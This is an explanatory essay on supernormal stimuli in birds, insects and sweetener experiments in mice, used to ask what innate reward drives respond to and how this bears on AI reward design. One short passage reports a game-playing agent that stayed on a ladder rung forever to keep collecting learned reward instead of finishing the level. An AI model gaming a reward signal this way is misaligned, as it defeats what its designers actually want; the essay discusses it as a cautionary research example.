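# Superstimuli as evidence about what innate rewards respond to

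## What a superstimulus can and cannot show about a drive

A superstimulus, which ethologists call a supernormal stimulus, is an object that evokes an innate response more strongly than the natural thing for which the response evolved. Niko Tinbergen coined the older term, "supernormal stimulus", while studying instinct in the mid-twentieth century. Barrett (2016) recounts in *Supernormal Stimuli* that Tinbergen and his students built false eggs that birds sat on, artificial butterflies that males courted and model fish that other males attacked, and that some of these dummies evoked stronger responses than anything in nature. Psychologists and popular writers have since extended the idea to people, usually citing sweets and pornography as examples.

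When a fake stimulus triggers a response, that is a clue to what the response depends on. Some writers conclude that animals only ever want surface features, and others that a machine trained by reward would end up wanting them too. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the other.

A person can enjoy a diet cola while knowing that it contains a sweetener and almost no energy. The sweetener presumably triggers the reward by acting on receptors in the tongue, though belief may also contribute. Elena Mainetto, Margaret Westwater and colleagues found that changing people's expectations about sugar altered how the brain's reward system processed sweetness, according to Neuroscience News' *Trick the Brain, Taste the Reward*.

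The target of motivation, meaning whatever an agent steers towards when it plans, is a different matter. For this drinker, it might be a sweet taste, caffeine, or a cola that will not make them fat. A drinker who wanted a cola that was not fattening would be annoyed to learn that the can held sugar, however good it tasted.

What a person is drawn to can also differ from what they endorse on reflection. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky writes in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* that he likes the taste of chocolate but wishes it were less harmful, and that he would accept either redesigned chocolate or redesigned biochemistry. Barrett, writing on Rorotoko about her book on the subject, hopes that people who recognise a superstimulus will use that knowledge to restrain themselves. Her advice assumes that a person can be drawn to something without endorsing it.

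A person's enjoyment of diet cola is decent evidence that sweetness can trigger reward without sugar. It is weak evidence that the person wants sweetness for its own sake, and no evidence that they would approve of a life arranged around sweetness.

### Four things a drive might respond to

A cue is a perceptible feature, such as sweetness or a red spot, that triggers an innate response. The tracked state is the condition that the cue usually signalled while the response evolved. Sweetness usually signalled usable calories, for example, and certain body shapes usually signalled a fertile partner. A drive might depend on the cue alone, or it might depend on the tracked state, so that sweetness is only weakly rewarding unless calories follow.

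A drive might also depend on a learned concept, so that it responds to what the animal takes a thing to be. A person can want a cola or a healthy lunch, and nobody is born with either idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the general point: a mind that desires chocolate must somehow represent chocolate.

The remaining candidate is the reward signal itself. An agent that wanted this signal would treat the drink as a means of producing a certain event in its own brain, and would swap it for a drug or an electrode that produced the same event. An agent's success at getting reward does not show that it wants the signal. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), a paper on language models, notes that a system can consistently earn high reward without internally representing reward.

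Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, argues that innate reactions have to start from cues. *Two Subsystems* (revised 2026) divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a small, mostly hardwired part in the hypothalamus and brainstem that issues rewards and reflexes. Mice, for example, run from an expanding dark blob overhead, which often means a bird. A mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise such blobs, but the genome cannot specify in advance which cortical neurons will do so. It therefore cannot wire those neurons to the circuit for running away, and the hardwired part needs its own crude detector. For the same reason, Byrnes argues, the hardwired part has no direct access to learned ideas such as debt or soy sauce.

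The argument makes it likely that reward starts out responding to cues, but it doesn't rule out other triggers later. Byrnes also proposes an indirect route, which Adam Marblestone describes sympathetically in Asterisk while conceding that the model's details are far from validated. In the model, learned predictors that Byrnes calls Thought Assessors come to anticipate what the hardwired part of the brain is about to do. Through them, a learned pattern such as "scientist I admire" can set off an innate reaction like shame.

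### Split tests

As long as sweet things nearly always contain sugar, an animal will eat a fig whether it responds to sweetness, responds to calories or has learned what a fig is. More observations of fig-eating will not distinguish these hypotheses, because all three predict the same behaviour.

Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the indeterminacy problem. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* illustrates it with neurons whose activity might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot. Even a complete set of experiments may not settle what the activity represents. But experimenters can answer the easier question of whether a response changes when the food is removed and the black dot remains.

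A split test can show whether a drive responds to a cue or to the state the cue tracks. It is an experiment or a natural case in which one occurs without the other. Dragonflies, for example, find water to lay their eggs in by the horizontal polarisation of light, but pools of oil polarise light more strongly than water does. Edge's *Selection and Perception* describes Horvath and Zeil's finding that oil attracts dragonflies more than water does, which is ruinous for those that follow the cue.

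| The drive depends on | Cue without the state (a sweet drink with no calories) | State without the cue (calories with no taste) |
|---|---|---|
| The cue | Full response | No response |
| The tracked state | Little response, or one that fades as the body registers the lack | Response, once the body registers the calories |
| A learned concept | Response if the animal takes the drink to be the thing it wants; learning the truth can end it | Response once the animal learns what the substance is |
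| The reward signal | Pursuit for as long as reward follows | Pursuit only if reward follows |

The bottom row shows a limit of the method. If sweetness triggers reward, an agent that wants sweetness and an agent that wants reward will both choose the diet drink. To tell them apart, an experimenter could supply the reward without the cue or the state, for example by stimulating the brain directly, or keep the drink and block the reward, and see whether the agent pursues the sweetness or the reward. Even then, the result needs careful interpretation, because an agent may keep working for a while out of habit.

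The tracked-state row also needs a qualification, because the brain detects calories only through signals. Some come from the tongue, and others come later from the gut or from metabolism (post-ingestive signals). A drive that depends on the state therefore depends on signals close enough to it that most fakes fail to reproduce them. A thorough enough fake would presumably work on any drive, so the contrast between cue and state is partly a matter of degree. Timing also matters, because a test that ends at the first sip can measure only what the tongue contributes. The dragonfly case has the same gap, since an insect that dies in the oil can't learn from it.

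Arguments about human drives often treat "superstimulus" and "split test" as interchangeable, but not every superstimulus separates a cue from the state it tracks. Yudkowsky's example is ice cream, which contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. It is also high in calories, so a fondness for it fits a drive for sweetness and a drive for energy equally well. Diet cola is sweet but has almost no calories, which makes it a split test even if nobody prefers it to fruit. A superstimulus that is also a split test provides evidence about the shape of the response. For example, insects' preference for oil over water suggests that attraction keeps rising with polarisation beyond the range found in ponds. If the oil were only as attractive as water, the result would not show whether the response has a ceiling.

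### Calories and offspring

A diet cola can taste sweet without providing energy, the state that the taste for sweetness tracks. Drinking it can also fail to improve reproductive success, which is the effect that led selection to spread that taste. It is easy to confuse the two when arguing about superstimuli.

When a person eats real sugar but never has children, their taste for sweetness has led them to calories, as it did for their ancestors, but the calories have led to no offspring. The drive has succeeded if the standard is reaching the state it tracks, but failed completely if the standard is reproduction. Yudkowsky's essay, which takes its title from a distinction drawn by the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, concerns reproduction. It argues that nobody who deliberately set out to maximise their genes' success would eat a cookie unless they were starving. That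 seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the taste for sweetness still leads people to calories.

Reproduction would make a poor training signal because, as Marblestone points out, it comes far too late in life to teach a young animal anything. He says this is why animals have intermediate rewards for food, warmth and play. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) used a simulation to test how reward relates to fitness. A learning agent moved about a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gained one point of fitness for every time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking added no fitness, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty.

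The researchers tested 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps, each assigning its own rewards to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The best function gave the agent −0.05 when it was hungry and thirsty but −0.01 when it was hungry and not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst, and only within a narrow range, because agents with too strong an incentive to avoid thirst gained little fitness. A good reward can therefore track a condition that has no fitness value of its own. So the fact that selection favoured one thing does not show either that the resulting drive tracks that thing or that it tracks only a surface cue.

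### Reward, value and the target of motivation

A reward function computes reward from the signals available at the moment. In an animal it is inborn circuitry, and in an AI it is code or a trained model. A value function is the learned estimate of how much future reward a situation or plan will bring. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto explain the difference in the *Introduction* to their textbook on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Reward indicates what is good immediately, value indicates what is good in the long run, and agents choose by value. A dull walk to the shop may bring no reward but still have a high value because of what you can buy there.

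The simplest rule for learning values, which they present in the chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning*, is

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

where

- s is the present situation and s′ the one that follows it;
- V(s) and V(s′) are the current estimates of their values, and the arrow means "replace the old V(s) with";
- r is the reward received on the way from s to s′;
- γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less than immediate reward;
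- α, the step size, sets how far a single experience moves the estimate.

The quantity in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one. In Sutton and Barto's example, a driver expects a 30-minute trip home but is still in a jam after 25 minutes, with perhaps 25 more to go. The driver can revise the original estimate towards 50 minutes before arriving.

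For the diet cola, let s be the state of holding the open can and s′ the state just after the first sip. Suppose V(s) = 0.2, V(s′) = 0.5 because more sips will follow, the sip brings a reward of r = 1, γ = 0.9, and α = 0.1. The better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. The error is 1.45 − 0.2 = 1.25, and adding a tenth of it to the old estimate gives V(s) = 0.2 + 0.125 = 0.325. The next time the person sees a can in the fridge and opens it, the same rule passes a little of that value back to the sight of the can, although seeing a can brings no reward.

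The rule has no term for calories. If r depends only on the tongue, diet and sugared cola raise the estimates equally. If post-ingestive signals add to or subtract from some later r, the estimates will diverge, as long as the drinker can tell the drinks apart beforehand. A fake can therefore trigger the reward function on the first sip and still lose its appeal over a month. A single tasting cannot show whether this will happen.

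Problems arise when engineers use value as if it were reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues with the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which the player has to use a ladder to reach a key. Their learned reward function gave reward in states from which real reward was likely to come, such as the ladder's top rung. The agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it could collect that reward repeatedly, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

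Value also differs from the target of motivation. V(s) measures how much reward a learner expects. It doesn't determine what the learner has in mind when it plans, which could be the taste, the can, the afternoon with friends or the reward. That depends on how the learner represents its situation, and the update rule is compatible with any of these.

Superstimuli interest AI researchers because an AI's reward must also be computed from something observable, such as a game score, a camera image or a person's rating. Sutton and Barto warn in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* that rewards must indicate what the designer really wants, but an observable stand-in can be present without it, much as sweetness can be present without sugar. The best-known version of this worry is about an AI rewarded for human smiles.

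## Birds and other animals: how an innate detector comes to prefer a fake

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half, and the parent responds by regurgitating food. Newly hatched chicks also peck at painted cardboard, so biologists can change one feature of a model bill at a time and count the pecks. Around 1950, biologists using this method found one of the best-known superstimuli.

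Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that innate behaviour responds to a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, even when the animal senses the rest. He cited David Lack's finding that robins defending a territory attacked a bundle of red breast feathers but ignored a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. He also cited Friedrich Goethe's test of two gull chicks with a pair of stuffed heads, one of which had its red patch painted over. The chicks pecked 66 times at the red patch and 26 times at the other head.

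### A red rod with white bands

In 1950 Tinbergen and A. C. Perdeck reported a longer series of tests, in which they showed newly hatched herring gull chicks a series of models and compared how much the chicks pecked at each. The chicks pecked as readily at a bill alone as at a bill attached to a head. They pecked more at a bill that was longer and thinner than a real one. The most effective model, a thin red rod with three white bands near its pointed tip, looked nothing like a gull.

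Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test this difference statistically, and they took their chicks from nests, where some may already have been fed. Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, repeated the comparison with 31 incubator-hatched chicks of a closely related species. She moved each model in front of a chick and counted its pecks for 30 seconds, starting with the first. The chicks clearly preferred the rod, but only by about 27 per cent. It received 21.7 pecks on average, compared with 17.1 for a flat model of a gull's head in profile.

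Tinbergen and Perdeck thought the rod worked because a chick crouching under its parent sees the bill from below, so the bill looks narrow and its red patch looks like a long streak. Ross-Smith tested this with a model of the bill's underside, which received 16.2 pecks, no more than the profile. The idea therefore has little support, and it also doesn't explain the white bands.

Not all gulls share the preference for a long, thin bill. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* (1962), Hailman tested how often nine laughing gull chicks pecked at model bills of different shapes. The long, thin bill received 20.7 pecks a minute and the normal one 26.8, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

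### The correction to the colour data

Tinbergen also showed chicks a series of yellow bills with patches of different colours. In the counts he published in 1948, the chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, although biology textbooks often cite the result as a preference for red.

Tinbergen later attributed this to a mistake in the design. He had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, and chicks lose interest in a model they see repeatedly. He adjusted the figures to correct for this, and in later accounts he described an experiment in which every model appeared equally often. *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009) points out that he never ran that experiment.

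The discrepancy came to light because Tinbergen left his data sheets and models behind when he moved from Leiden to Oxford. Machteld (2013), a former doctoral student of Carel ten Cate, recalls on her laboratory's blog that the material somehow ended up with her supervisor. Ten Cate compared it with Tinbergen's publications and found that successive accounts drifted further from the data, including on when and how the experiment took place. In one of them, the Dutch article *Zilvermeeuwennieuws*, written after 1953, Tinbergen cites his 1948 article for the finding that newly hatched chicks tend to peck at all red objects, although black had come first in that article.

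Textbooks simplified the result further. Macmillan's *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment* describes the red dot as necessary for pecking, but Goethe's chicks had already pecked dozens of times at a bill without a dot.

Ten Cate's group then ran both versions of the experiment with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red-patched model more often than the others, it was not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed every model equally often, red came first and the other models kept their previous order. Tinbergen's guess about his mistake was right, but for six decades readers mistook a corrected figure for an observed one. The replication also shows that a peck count reflects the chick's recent history as well as its innate detector, since changing how often the models were shown was enough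 to move red from first place.

Showing chicks two models at once avoids the problem of unequal exposure. Collias and Collias (1957), in *The Response of Chicks of the Franklin's Gull to Parental Bill-Color*, put incubator-hatched chicks in a box in front of two model heads whose bills flashed in different colours. Adult Franklin's gulls have red bills. The chicks pecked a red bill 3,150 times and a green one 633 times. In a second comparison, they pecked a red bill 1,076 times and a white one 143 times. The evidence that gull chicks prefer red therefore does not depend on Tinbergen's adjusted data.

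### Giant eggs and the adding-up of features

Incubating birds are the other classic case. Tinbergen described an oystercatcher that tried to sit on an egg several times the size of its own, while its real egg lay beside it. Gerard Baerends and Rudolf Drent later spent many years studying which eggs herring gulls prefer. They placed two dummy eggs on the rim of a nest and recorded which one the returning gull rolled in first. Gulls preferred larger eggs to smaller, speckled to plain, and green to brown.

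Baerends and Drent also measured how gulls weighed one feature against another. If a gull chose a small speckled egg over a slightly larger plain one, they enlarged the plain egg until the gull's choice changed. The size difference at that point showed how much speckling affected the choice. The features seemed to contribute independently to a single total, which ethologists call heterogeneous summation. If the response depends on a total, a fake can beat the natural object without resembling it, by exaggerating a few features and lacking the others.

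Ross-Smith tested the idea on 22 incubator-hatched chicks by adding the red rod's features, one at a time, to the ordinary model head.

| Model | Mean pecks in 30 seconds | Gain over the ordinary head |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 | – |
| Bill as thin as the rod | 10.5 | 0.1 |
| Bill twice as long | 11.1 | 0.6 |
| Red bill | 13.9 | 3.5 |
| Three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 | 6.7 |
| Red rod with three white stripes | 20.9 | 10.5 |

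The four separate gains add up to 10.95 pecks, close to the rod's advantage of 10.50. Nearly all of that total comes from the stripes and the colour, and hardly any from the length and thinness that Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation emphasised.

Adding up the earlier gains did not predict the results when Ross-Smith gave the head three of the rod's features at a time, in a test with another 22 chicks. A long, thin, red bill without stripes received 14.1 pecks, well below the 20.1 for the ordinary head, although the summed gains would have put it above. The rod received 22.0 in this run, so its advantage over the ordinary head had almost disappeared. Ross-Smith suggests that chicks reach a maximum pecking rate once a model has enough of the effective features. That could explain why the highest scores were so close together, but not why the long, thin, red bill did so badly.

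Hailman's laughing gulls did not add features up in this way either. They pecked 1.1 times a minute at a head without a bill and 7.1 times at a bill without a head, a total of 8.2, but 19.2 times at the complete model. Summation is a reasonable first approximation for some responses and a poor one for others.

### Why the peak can lie outside the natural range

John Staddon offered an evolutionary explanation in 1975. Suppose a bird's eggs vary between 9 and 11 units in size, and the pebbles and other debris around its nest are mostly smaller.

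1. A bird that rolls pebbles into its nest wastes effort and may damage its eggs, so selection weakens the response to small objects.
2. A bird that ignores its own eggs loses them, so selection strengthens the response to objects of normal egg size.
3. Egg-like objects of size 15 hardly ever occur. A bird's response to them has no effect on its survival, and selection cannot lower it.
4. Any inherited change that makes the response rise with size helps to separate eggs from pebbles. If the same change also makes the response go on rising past size 11, the bird pays nothing for it.

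A detector that follows the rule "the larger, the better" works well for natural eggs, but it also makes a bird prefer a giant fake. This explanation assumes that preferring oversized objects did less harm than preferring undersized ones. If oversized objects had been common and harmful, birds that preferred them would have left fewer offspring.

Some evidence is consistent with a response that gets stronger as the cue increases within its natural range. *Begging response of gull chicks to the red spot* reports that chicks pecked more at a dummy with a larger red spot, even though the spots varied no more than those of real parents. A larger cue does not always produce a stronger response, though. When Ross-Smith varied the thickness of the red rod, pecking was highest at 3 to 4.5 millimetres and lower at 10 millimetres.

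Learning can shift a preference in a similar way within one lifetime. In 1959 Harley Hanson trained pigeons to peck a key for food when it was lit at a wavelength of 550 nanometres, and gave them none when the wavelength was slightly longer. In later tests the birds pecked most at about 540 nanometres, a colour they had never been rewarded for pecking. In this effect, called peak shift, the strongest response moves past the rewarded stimulus, in the direction away from the unrewarded one.

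A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that an animal gets food for responding to size 10 and none for responding to size 8. Experience with size 10 produces a tendency to respond, E, which spreads to similar sizes. Experience with size 8 produces a weaker tendency to hold back, I, which also spreads:

E(x) = exp(−(x − 10)²/8)

I(x) = 0.5 · exp(−(x − 8)²/8)

The strength of the response to size x is the difference, E(x) − I(x).

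| Size x | Tendency to respond, E | Tendency to hold back, I | Net response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 10.6 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| 12 | 0.61 | 0.07 | 0.54 |

At size 10, E is at its peak and therefore almost flat, while I is still falling, so a slightly larger size reduces E less than it reduces I. The net response peaks where the two curves have the same slope, which happens when (x − 10) · E(x) = (x − 8) · I(x), at a size of about 10.6. The animal therefore responds most strongly to a size it has never encountered, even though the calculation includes no separate preference for that size.

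With the same numbers, sizes between 10 and about 11.2 get a stronger response than the rewarded size, but size 12 gets a weaker one. Peak shift of this kind can therefore explain a preference for a somewhat larger egg, but not easily one for an egg several times too large. Subtraction also gets a detail of Hanson's experiment wrong. His pigeons pecked faster at their new favourite colour than pigeons trained only with the rewarded colour pecked at theirs, whereas the model predicts slower pecking.

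Stefano Ghirlanda and Magnus Enquist argued in a 2003 review that peak shift and the preference for superstimuli are essentially the same, because both result from the way any recognition system extends its response to new cases. On this view, it matters less whether evolution or experience trained the system. They also distinguished dimensions such as loudness, where the response often keeps rising, from dimensions such as the colour of a light, where it usually peaks. This distinction would help explain the preference for giant eggs.

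Innate preferences are hard to equate with peak shift because, as Ross-Smith notes, peak shift can only exaggerate an existing trait, while some innate preferences are for traits the species lacks. Female least auklets, for example, prefer males wearing artificial crests, though males of their species don't grow crests.

Enquist and Anthony Arak had studied the question in 1993 with small artificial neural networks. Each network received a simple picture on a grid of input units, passed it through an intermediate layer and produced a single number, the strength of its response. They let the networks evolve by keeping those that best distinguished pictures of their own "species" from other pictures. The resulting networks responded more strongly to some patterns they had never encountered than to the pictures used to select them. When the pictures could evolve too, they became more exaggerated,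 although the exaggeration carried no information about a mate's quality.

Marian Dawkins and Tim Guilford objected in 1995 that researchers were reading too much into such simple networks, which have little in common with a real nervous system. The outcome also depends on which wrong answers the modeller includes. A network that has to reject oversized pictures as well as undersized ones is less likely to prefer large ones. The simulations show that a recognition system can acquire such a bias as a by-product, but not that a particular animal's bias arose this way. For most species, nobody knows what the ancestral "pebbles" were.

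Some of a gull chick's preferences may not have evolved for begging. In *Brightness Dependence of Colour Preferences in Herring Gull Chicks*, Delius and Thompson let chicks approach one of two lit panels, with no bill in sight. In their first experiment, the chicks chose red over green in 69 to 81 per cent of trials, depending on how bright the red was. Earlier tests had also found a preference for blue, for which Delius and Thompson could find no clear function. In *The Pecking Response of Young Arctic Terns Sterna macrura*, Quine and Cullen (1964) argued that movement draws tern chicks' pecks because of how the eye works in general, whereas other preferences, such as a strong response to blue, could well be adaptations to feeding. So a superstimulus may exploit properties of an animal's vision that have little to do with the object it seems to imitate.

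### Cuckoo chicks and beer bottles

The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests, and its hatchling throws out the host's eggs or chicks. A pair of reed warblers then raises a single cuckoo that needs roughly as much food as four of their own young. Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nicholas Davies reported in 1999 that reed warblers adjust how much food they bring according to two cues, the total area of open mouths and the rate of calling. One cuckoo's open mouth has a smaller area than a whole brood's, but the chick makes up for this by calling so fast that it sounds like a nest full of warblers.

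The same group had tested the calls separately. They put a single blackbird or song thrush chick, about as large as a cuckoo chick, in reed warbler nests. The warblers brought it less food than they bring a cuckoo chick, but they brought it more when a loudspeaker by the nest played cuckoo calls than when it didn't.

The reed warbler data suggest that a cuckoo chick's mouth is a weaker cue than a brood's mouths, but that its calls compensate, bringing the total signal close to what a normal brood would produce. Popular accounts often say that hosts find the cuckoo's huge red mouth irresistible. Ross-Smith's review gives a version of this view, but also cites Noble and colleagues, who found that the red colour was not a supernormal stimulus for three common hosts. Cuckoo chicks are a good split test because they provide the cues without any offspring of the host's, but they give little evidence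 that the warblers' response peaks outside the natural range.

In 1983, Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz reported seeing male jewel beetles of the species *Julodimorpha bakewelli* trying to mate with discarded brown beer bottles in Western Australia. Females are large and brown, with dimpled wing cases, and the bottles had rows of small bumps near the base that reflected light in a similar way. When Gwynne and Rentz put four bottles on open ground, two attracted beetles within half an hour. In all, the researchers saw six males mount a bottle, and none of them left until someone removed them. One male stayed on while ants bit his genitals. A wine bottle of a different shade of brown attracted no beetles.

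The sample was only six males, and there was no comparison with real females. The observation shows that a bottle is enough to trigger mating behaviour, and the beetles' refusal to leave makes it plausible that the bottle was a stronger stimulus than a real female. Nothing after contact seems to have corrected the mistake.

In both cases the response harms the animal that makes it, but only the cuckoo benefits. The brewery attracted beetles by accident and gained nothing from it, whereas a cuckoo chick whose calls bring more food is more likely to survive and reproduce. Selection on cuckoos therefore favors whatever triggers the hosts' detector.

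### Releasing a behaviour and rewarding it

The experiments counted gull chicks' pecks over 30 seconds, which measures how strongly red rods release pecking but doesn't show that chicks find them more rewarding than their parents' bills. A stimulus releases a behaviour if it sets the behaviour off, and is rewarding if the animal will learn to do something new to get it or returns to where it found it.

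Tinbergen's own examples show how much releasing a behavior can differ from rewarding the animal. Many birds flee from a cardboard shape with a short neck, because birds of prey have short necks. The shape is an excellent releaser of escape, but the birds would presumably not work to see it. A male stickleback flees from a model with a red belly when he is outside his own territory, but attacks the same model when he is inside it.

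Egg-rolling raises a different doubt. When an egg lies just outside the nest, a greylag goose hooks her bill over it and pulls it back towards her. Konrad Lorenz and Tinbergen found in the 1930s that if the egg slips away or an experimenter removes it, the goose often finishes the movement without it. Her starting the movement therefore does not show that she was trying to obtain an egg, let alone that she wanted one of a particular size.

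It is unclear whether the red rod releases begging or feeding. Ross-Smith describes a 1981 study by Conover and Miller, who noticed that chicks gave begging calls at models resembling a real head but were almost silent while pecking vigorously at a rod. They concluded that the chicks took the rod for food. If they are right, the rod is not an exaggerated parent. Ross-Smith's chicks did tend to choose food items that were red, thin or striped, as some worms are, though she could not rule out that the preference is an accident of the nervous system.

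A direct test could make the rod appear whenever the chick stepped on a pedal, and see whether the chick stepped on the pedal more often. Travis Thompson ran a similar experiment with Siamese fighting fish in 1963. Males learned to swim through a ring when doing so showed them a rival, a sight that also releases their threat display. A single stimulus can therefore release one behaviour and reward another, but it took a learning experiment to establish this, as it did for conditioned sexual responses in quail.

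Some evidence from gull chicks points the other way. Uli Weidmann found that young black-headed gulls stop pecking at a red bill if it never brings food. If seeing a red bill were enough of a reward in itself, they should have kept pecking. This evidence is weak, because chicks also tire of any model they see repeatedly, and the two effects are hard to separate.

### How pecking sharpens with experience

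Hailman's *The Ontogeny of an Instinct* (1967) showed that pecking, a standard example of instinct, develops over a laughing gull chick's first days. Newly hatched chicks often miss. Their aim improves over three or four days, even in chicks kept in the dark, so part of the change is better coordination.

Food also changes what the chicks peck at. Hailman and later researchers trained gull chicks to prefer a model of another species' head by feeding them when they pecked at it. A black-headed gull chick raised by kittiwake parents had the preferences of a kittiwake chick by its third day. But the training fails if newly hatched chicks hardly ever peck at the model, because they then have few chances to learn.

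The innate detector therefore directs a chick's first pecks, and the results of those pecks soon change what the chick responds to. A loose detector may even help the chick. Real parents differ in the size and shade of their red patches, and Ross-Smith suggests that a chick that first pecks at a wide range of things can quickly learn what its own parents look like.

Tinbergen and Perdeck tested their models on newly hatched chicks, which had had little time to learn any of this. Experience can matter a lot. Tinbergen's review describes a male cichlid fish that Alfred Seitz had reared alone, which courted very simple models, including a silvery ball. Males that had grown up with other fish never courted any model, however closely it resembled a female.

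## Sweeteners: what the tongue rewards and what the gut checks

A gull chick's pecks show what releases pecking, but not whether the chick finds a fake rewarding. Saccharin provides better evidence of reward. In 1950 Fred Sheffield and Thornton Roby reported that hungry rats would learn a response to obtain a saccharin solution. Rats get no energy from saccharin and excrete it unchanged, so it provides a sweet taste without the energy intake that sweetness normally tracks.

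The result was hard to reconcile with the leading theory of motivation at the time, Clark Hull's proposal that an event is rewarding because it reduces a bodily need. On this theory, food rewards a hungry rat by making it less hungry. A rat that drinks saccharin needs food just as badly afterwards, so it should have had no reason to learn.

Sheffield and Roby concluded that the taste of saccharin was rewarding in its own right. A rat's first food, its mother's milk, is slightly sweet, so Hull's supporters could reply that rats learn to value sweetness as a sign of food, much as people learn to value money. But learned rewards normally fade once they stop leading to anything, and the hungry rats kept responding for saccharin.

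Another reply distinguishes a need from the drive it produces. A sweet taste might ease a rat's hunger for a while even though the rat still needs food. This version of Hull's theory is harder to refute because it lets reward depend on signs that a need is about to be met.

Either way, rats will work for sweetness without calories. To test whether calories add to the reward, an experimenter has to supply them without the sweet taste.

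### Sugar that mice cannot taste

Garvin Holman came close to doing this in 1968. As Sclafani (2016) recounts in *Ingestive Classics*, Holman let hungry rats drink a flavoured saccharin solution for five minutes and then pumped liquid food into their stomachs. The rats came to prefer the flavour that preceded the food. They never tasted the food, but the saccharin was sweet, so the experiment did not remove sweetness altogether.

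Forty years later, de Araujo, Oliveira-Maia and colleagues (2008), in *Food reward in the absence of taste receptor signaling*, used mice that could not taste sweetness because they lacked TRPM5, a protein that taste cells need to signal it. Scitizen's *Food Reward in the Absence of Taste Receptor Signaling* (2008) describes the training. In daily 30-minute sessions, the mice found sucrose solution on one side of the cage one day and water on the other side the next. They were indifferent at first but came to prefer the sucrose during training.

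In a final test, both bottles contained water, and the mice still drank almost exclusively on the side where the sucrose had been. They could not have been responding to the taste, smell or texture of sugar. They had learned to prefer that side because of what had happened after they drank there.

The researchers then repeated the experiment with sucralose, a sweetener that provides no calories. Ordinary mice drank it eagerly, but the sweet-blind mice never developed a preference for it. The researchers also measured dopamine, a chemical messenger central to reward learning. It rose in ordinary mice after both sucrose and sucralose, but in sweet-blind mice only after sucrose.

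Accounts differ on how quickly the preference appeared. Scientific American's *Sensing Sweets Without Taste* gives a figure of about ten minutes, which is hard to reconcile with days of training, though that may be the length of a test.

*Hypothalamic melanin concentrating hormone neurons communicate the nutrient value of sugar* used a similar method to identify brain cells involved in the effect. After training, two control groups of sweet-blind mice chose the sucrose side 70 and 79 per cent of the time. Sweet-blind mice without melanin-concentrating hormone neurons chose it 50 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance. When the researchers used light to activate these neurons while mice drank sucralose, the mice came to prefer sucralose to sucrose.

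So sweetness can be rewarding without calories, and sugar can be rewarding even when its sweetness isn't tasted. A drive for sweetness alone or for calories alone would not produce both results.

### Glucose against a sweetener

In *The Gut-Brain Axis Mediates Sugar Preference*, Tan, Sisti and colleagues (2020) gave nine mice a choice between a bottle of glucose solution and a bottle of acesulfame K, a calorie-free sweetener, and counted every lick electronically. They chose concentrations that mice find about equally attractive at first. The mice always had food and were not thirsty.

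At first the mice drank from both bottles at similar rates. Their preference changed markedly within 24 hours, and by 48 hours they were drinking almost only glucose. Mice that could not taste sweetness also switched to sugar, so the change did not depend on a subtle difference in sweetness. A test lasting only the first hour would have suggested that mice care only about how a drink tastes.

The researchers traced the signal from the intestine to the brain. Glucose in the gut activated fibres of the vagus nerve, which runs from the internal organs to the brainstem. These fibres activated neurons in a brainstem region called the caudal nucleus of the solitary tract. Acesulfame K in the gut did not activate this region. When the researchers cut the vagus nerve in the neck, the region stopped responding to glucose.

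They then used a toxin to silence the brainstem neurons that glucose had activated. The six treated mice still preferred both glucose and sweetener to water. But when they could choose between glucose and sweetener, they drank as much of one as the other, even after 48 hours. Silencing the neurons had removed their preference for sugar over sweetener but not their attraction to sweetness.

The reverse experiment used two sugar-free, artificially sweetened drinks, cherry and grape, one sweeter than the other. The researchers had altered eight mice so that a drug would activate their sugar-responsive brainstem neurons. At first, these mice took 18 per cent of their drink from the less sweet bottle. The researchers then added the drug to that bottle, and after 48 hours of exposure to the drugged drink, the mice took 61 per cent from it. In unaltered mice, the drug made almost no difference.

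The drug reproduced the effect of sugar without sugar or calories, so the preference must depend on the activity of these neurons. But a preference for glucose may not always require the vagus nerve. *Learning of food preferences*, a review, notes that in several studies animals still learned to prefer a flavour paired with glucose after surgeons had cut the vagus nerve below the diaphragm.

### Silencing sensor cells in the gut

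The vagus nerve detects sugar through neuropod cells, which are sensor cells scattered through the lining of the intestine. They connect with the vagus nerve much as taste cells on the tongue connect with nerves in the mouth. In *The preference for sugar over sweetener depends on a gut sensor cell*, Buchanan, Rupprecht and colleagues (2022) found that vagal neurons alone in a dish rarely responded to glucose or sucralose, but did respond when the dish also contained neuropod cells.

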